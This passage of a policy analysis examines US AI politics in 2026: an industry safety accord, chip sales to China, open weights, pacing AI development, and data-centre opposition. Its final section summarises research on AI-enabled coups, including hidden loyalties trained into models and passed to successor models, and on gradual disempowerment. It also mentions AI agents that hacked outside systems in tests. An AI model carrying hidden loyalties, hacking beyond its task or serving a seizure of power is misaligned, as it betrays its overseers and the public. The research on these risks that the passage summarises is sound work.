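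As in a financial audit, the company pays the firm that inspects it. But a financial auditor follows rules that someone else wrote, and a regulator inspects the auditor. Under the Accord, the companies meet among themselves to update the standards. Some directors' independence is also doubtful. Zuckerberg and Musk can each elect every director of their companies, so a board committee at Meta or SpaceX could stop a release only if Zuckerberg or Musk tolerated it.

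Trump gained an answer to public fear of AI five weeks before the midterm elections, without having to ask Congress for anything. The companies gained federal approval for rules they had written. Rugaber and colleagues note that some of the signatories were already taking some of these steps, so keeping the promise requires little change from them. Microsoft and Amazon made no such promise, although both train their own models and run much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on their machines.

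Zuckerberg said the aim was to give Americans and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). An audit could justify that confidence if outsiders learned the results. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the quoted text does not require anyone to publish them.

The signatories also disagree about what they signed. The text allows that it may one day "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", whereas Sacks treated the job as done. Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry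 accord*). The Accord therefore settled points that none of the parties much minded and left the main dispute, over binding law, unresolved.

### Chip sales to China

The industry and the government disagree most openly over selling AI chips to China. Since 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell China their most advanced chips. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the rules. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. That December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.

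Trump called the payment a tariff. The word matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the chips come from Taiwan and can pass through the United States on their way to China, so the US government can charge an import duty on them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

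The department then approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked for. Tencent was allowed 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports these figures from records that a House committee released in November. Tencent and Alibaba are both on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, so one department was licensing sales to buyers that another considered a danger. Some approved buyers were added to the list only after they had their licences.

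The U.S. has approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, but the records label them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so nobody outside the companies knows how many arrived. Chinese officials had discouraged purchases of an earlier Nvidia chip and may have done so again. If most of the approved chips were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have more memory, they would amount to nearly 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. If all of the approved chips had sold at an assumed price of $25,000 each, the sellers would have earned about $22 billion and the U.S. government $5.5 billion.

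Nvidia's Huang argues that sales keep Chinese developers on American technology, and that a ban would give Huawei a protected market. Anthropic's Amodei says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) sets out both positions. Each man's view suits his company, because Nvidia earns money from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that are short of chips.

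Amodei and Huang disagree largely because they are considering different periods. Amodei is almost certainly right that Nvidia's chips would help Chinese labs in the next year or two, because the labs have so little compute. Huang's argument is about the next decade, and it holds only if Chinese officials let companies keep depending on Nvidia when they have alternatives. In 2025 officials were already telling companies to buy elsewhere, which suggests that Huawei will get its protected market whatever Washington decides.

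The big cloud companies clash with Nvidia over chip sales to China. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon, which were both waiting for chips, supported it. Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied against a version of the bill.

Nvidia's position weakened in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. US officials suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. US authorities also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies. The board reinstated Jensen Huang within weeks. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and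 Feldman, 2026).

Officials responded in opposite ways. Huang told senators on 3 December that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of office, and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Bessent publicly demanded to know who at Nvidia had been responsible for following the export rules (Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026)). Lawmakers attacked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, because his department had refused to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out.

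At the hearing Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had obeyed the law. He still defended selling older chips there with the government's permission. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called that "totally unacceptable". The same day the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

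- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

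These bills had not become law by 4 December. If they do, Congress will overrule the industry's most valuable supplier during an investment boom and take some control of licences from the president. That looks like the kind of costly rule that Block's theory has trouble explaining. But the extra cost to Nvidia is smaller than it seems, because the company had already stopped selling the H200 in China and had told investors to expect no revenue there, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, but its workers do not vote in American elections.

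### Publishing the weights

Whether a company benefits from open weights depends on what it sells. Nvidia gains from any popular model that runs on its chips, so it publishes models itself. A cloud company can rent out machines to run an open model without paying the lab that made it. A lab that relies on subscriptions loses customers to free models, though it may want outside developers to adopt its technology. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its best ones closed. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Zuckerberg, once the best-known advocate of openness, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source".

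Officials have weighed security against competition with China and have mostly chosen competition. In 2024, President Biden's Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring for risks. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged companies to publish them. Nobody in the White House has explained how this fits the Accord, under which companies promise to monitor their models after deployment. A lab cannot monitor a model that other people run on their own computers, so a strict auditor would struggle to approve an open release.

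### How fast to go

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the call. By then the labs had disclosed that AI agents had hacked outside systems during tests. OpenAI stopped the release of a new model the day before the Accord, and Altman said on television that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

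Trump promised the next day that he would "never stifle" the technology. Company heads were asking for a slowdown and the president was refusing it, a reversal of their usual roles. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November, set out a detailed plan. Labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block a risky training run. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

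Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning rules that an industry obtains for its own benefit, usually because large companies can afford to follow them and new competitors cannot. The charge has some merit. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and safety reports far more easily than a start-up can, and Amodei would help write the definition of a risky model if Congress took up the plan.

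The waiting period is evidence against regulatory capture, because it would hurt the leader most. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026, so a delay of 60 to 90 days could use up half to three-quarters of that lead if competitors in China did not wait. A company that wanted only to protect its position would ask for licences without the delay. If writing the rules for one's own industry is capture, the Accord fits at least as well, since Zuckerberg drafted it and Sacks praised it.

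A chief executive can also ask for a law while believing it will never pass. Amodei's request is more credible than Altman's because Anthropic has spent money supporting candidates who favour stronger rules, while OpenAI's president has funded the other side.

Compute owners have said less about pace. ABC News reported that the five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that the International Energy Agency expected spending to rise 75% in 2026, which would bring it to about $700 billion. Companies that invest so much in new machines have reason to fear anything that lowers demand for them. But if training were limited, many of those machines would still be busy with other work.

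### Where the lines run

The matrix sets out the American positions. It puts chip sellers beside compute owners because both depend on demand for machines.

| Issue | Compute owners and chip sellers | Deployers | State managers | Where the line runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data centres | For | For | Federal officials for, many local ones against | Inside the state |
| Foreign digital taxes | Against, above all Google, Meta and Amazon | Independent labs have little at stake | Against | Between countries |
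| Overriding state AI laws | Mostly for | OpenAI and Google for, Anthropic against a blanket ban | White House for, state attorneys general against | Inside deployers and the state |
| The Accord | Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed, Amazon and Microsoft did not | All five leading labs covered | White House for | Over whether a law should follow |
| Chip sales to China | Nvidia for, Amazon and Microsoft for serving Americans first | Anthropic against | White House for older chips, many in Congress against | Inside compute and the state |
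| Open weights | Nvidia for, cloud companies can profit either way | OpenAI publishes some, Anthropic none | White House encourages them | Inside deployers |
| A legal brake on pace | Reason to oppose it, few clear statements | Anthropic for, others for a slowdown in general terms | White House against, some in Congress for an outright ban | Between some labs and the White House |

Only the last row comes close to a contest between two of the groups, and even there, Sanders and Casar, who want to ban superintelligent AI altogether, are state managers too. The matrix doesn't show how much each side cares. Nvidia has billions of dollars a quarter at stake in China, whereas Microsoft wants chips kept at home only until it has enough of them.

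### Does outside pressure push them together?

Local opposition to data centres has probably done more than any other outside pressure to unite companies and federal officials. Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion in American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In Chandler, Arizona, the former US senator Kyrsten Sinema lobbied for a data centre and warned local planners that the federal government would soon override them. The city council unanimously rejected the project in December 2025.

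By autumn 2026 the backlash was forcing candidates across the country to take positions on data centres, according to a Newsweek article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). The companies and the White House responded together. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI had signed a non-binding pledge to cover their data centres' energy needs without passing the cost to consumers, according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*. Trump said then that data centres "need some PR help". In September he said AI executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or help lower energy costs, and he backed rapid expansion despite residents' concerns (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)).

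The alliance between the companies changes with the subject of the pledge. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed both pledges. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle signed only the electricity pledge, and Anthropic and Nvidia signed only the safety pledge. Companies joined where they had interests to protect, so their alliance is looser than a ruling group with a common programme.

Pressure from Congress seems to unite the groups when it falls on all of them and to split them when one company can lose without the others. The chip bills hurt Nvidia, help American companies that want its chips and please Anthropic, so nobody else had to defend Nvidia to protect their own interests. The White House also shifted its tone. After the hearing, a spokesman said America's most advanced chips "must go to" American companies, though he insisted this was nothing new. The Sanders and Casar bill threatens every lab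 and every chip order, and Amodei and Sacks are on the same side against it, since neither wants a general ban. That agreement has not been tested, because few people expect the bill to pass soon.

### If they stopped needing people

The partners in Tan and Thelen's techno-nationalist alliance need each other, and even Rikap's "frenemies" have to tolerate each other. Each side also needs thousands of ordinary people who can refuse to cooperate. OpenAI's board lost its 2023 fight with Sam Altman because the staff threatened to leave, and a president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers and clerks to cooperate.

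People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, and an attempt fails if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. Once AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, a leader could replace the people who might refuse with systems built to obey. Those systems would have only the scruples their developers had trained into them.

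The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and ministries with AI that obeys one person. A lab executive could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to later models it helps build. An army that bought those models would be using AI loyal to someone else. Or a small group could keep for itself models far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The most likely culprits are the people this report covers, including heads of labs and heads of state.

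Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want labs and governments to agree on rules against such uses, inspect models for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest capabilities among several parties. They also want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier. The Accord's auditors could in principle look for hidden loyalties, but its quoted text does not mention them. It mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking. The directors who would receive the auditors' report may also owe their seats to the executive under suspicion.

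*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that could arise without anyone plotting it. The paper argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, companies and governments depend less on people and have less reason to listen to them. The paper compares this to states that live on oil, which have less need of their citizens' taxes and so less reason to give them a say.

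Competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to AI. An executive who insists on understanding every decision loses to one who lets AI decide, and a ministry that keeps its clerks looks slow beside one that has replaced them. Each step seems sensible to whoever takes it, but even owners and officials could end up only formally in charge of systems they no longer direct. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that a few people could take all the power, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that everyone, including those few, could lose it.

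Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted in an online reply that gradual disempowerment would happen if each AI system reliably did what its owner wanted at little extra cost. He reasoned that owners could ask their AI where events were leading and tell it to change course. This is a good answer for people who own AI, but it offers much less to workers who own none, and it does not remove the pressure on owners whose competitors refuse to slow down.

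Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the timetable in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and expect much human work to shift toward supervising it. Armies and courts do change slowly, but the labs may move faster because they are the first users of their own models and the people who could slow them down work there. In "Pacing the Frontier", employees asked for limits on automated AI development, a technology that would make their own resignations less of a threat.

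Both warnings also fail to distinguish dependence on ordinary people from dependence on AI suppliers. An official who replaces ten thousand clerks with AI no longer needs the clerks, but needs a lab's model and a compute owner's data centre more than before. The alliance between compute owners, deployers and state managers could then become tighter while everyone outside it lost influence. Something like this already exists in the Gulf monarchies, whose rulers depend little on taxpayers but heavily on American chip licences.

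The groups would stop needing each other only if one organisation held the chips, the models and the means of force. A government could get there by taking over a lab and its data centres. Existing chips would keep working for years, but the government would still need new ones, and therefore the foreign factories that make them and the engineers who run those factories. This makes it harder to keep power permanently than to seize it suddenly. An early warning would be a lab or ministry that lost most of its staff in a dispute and carried on as before.
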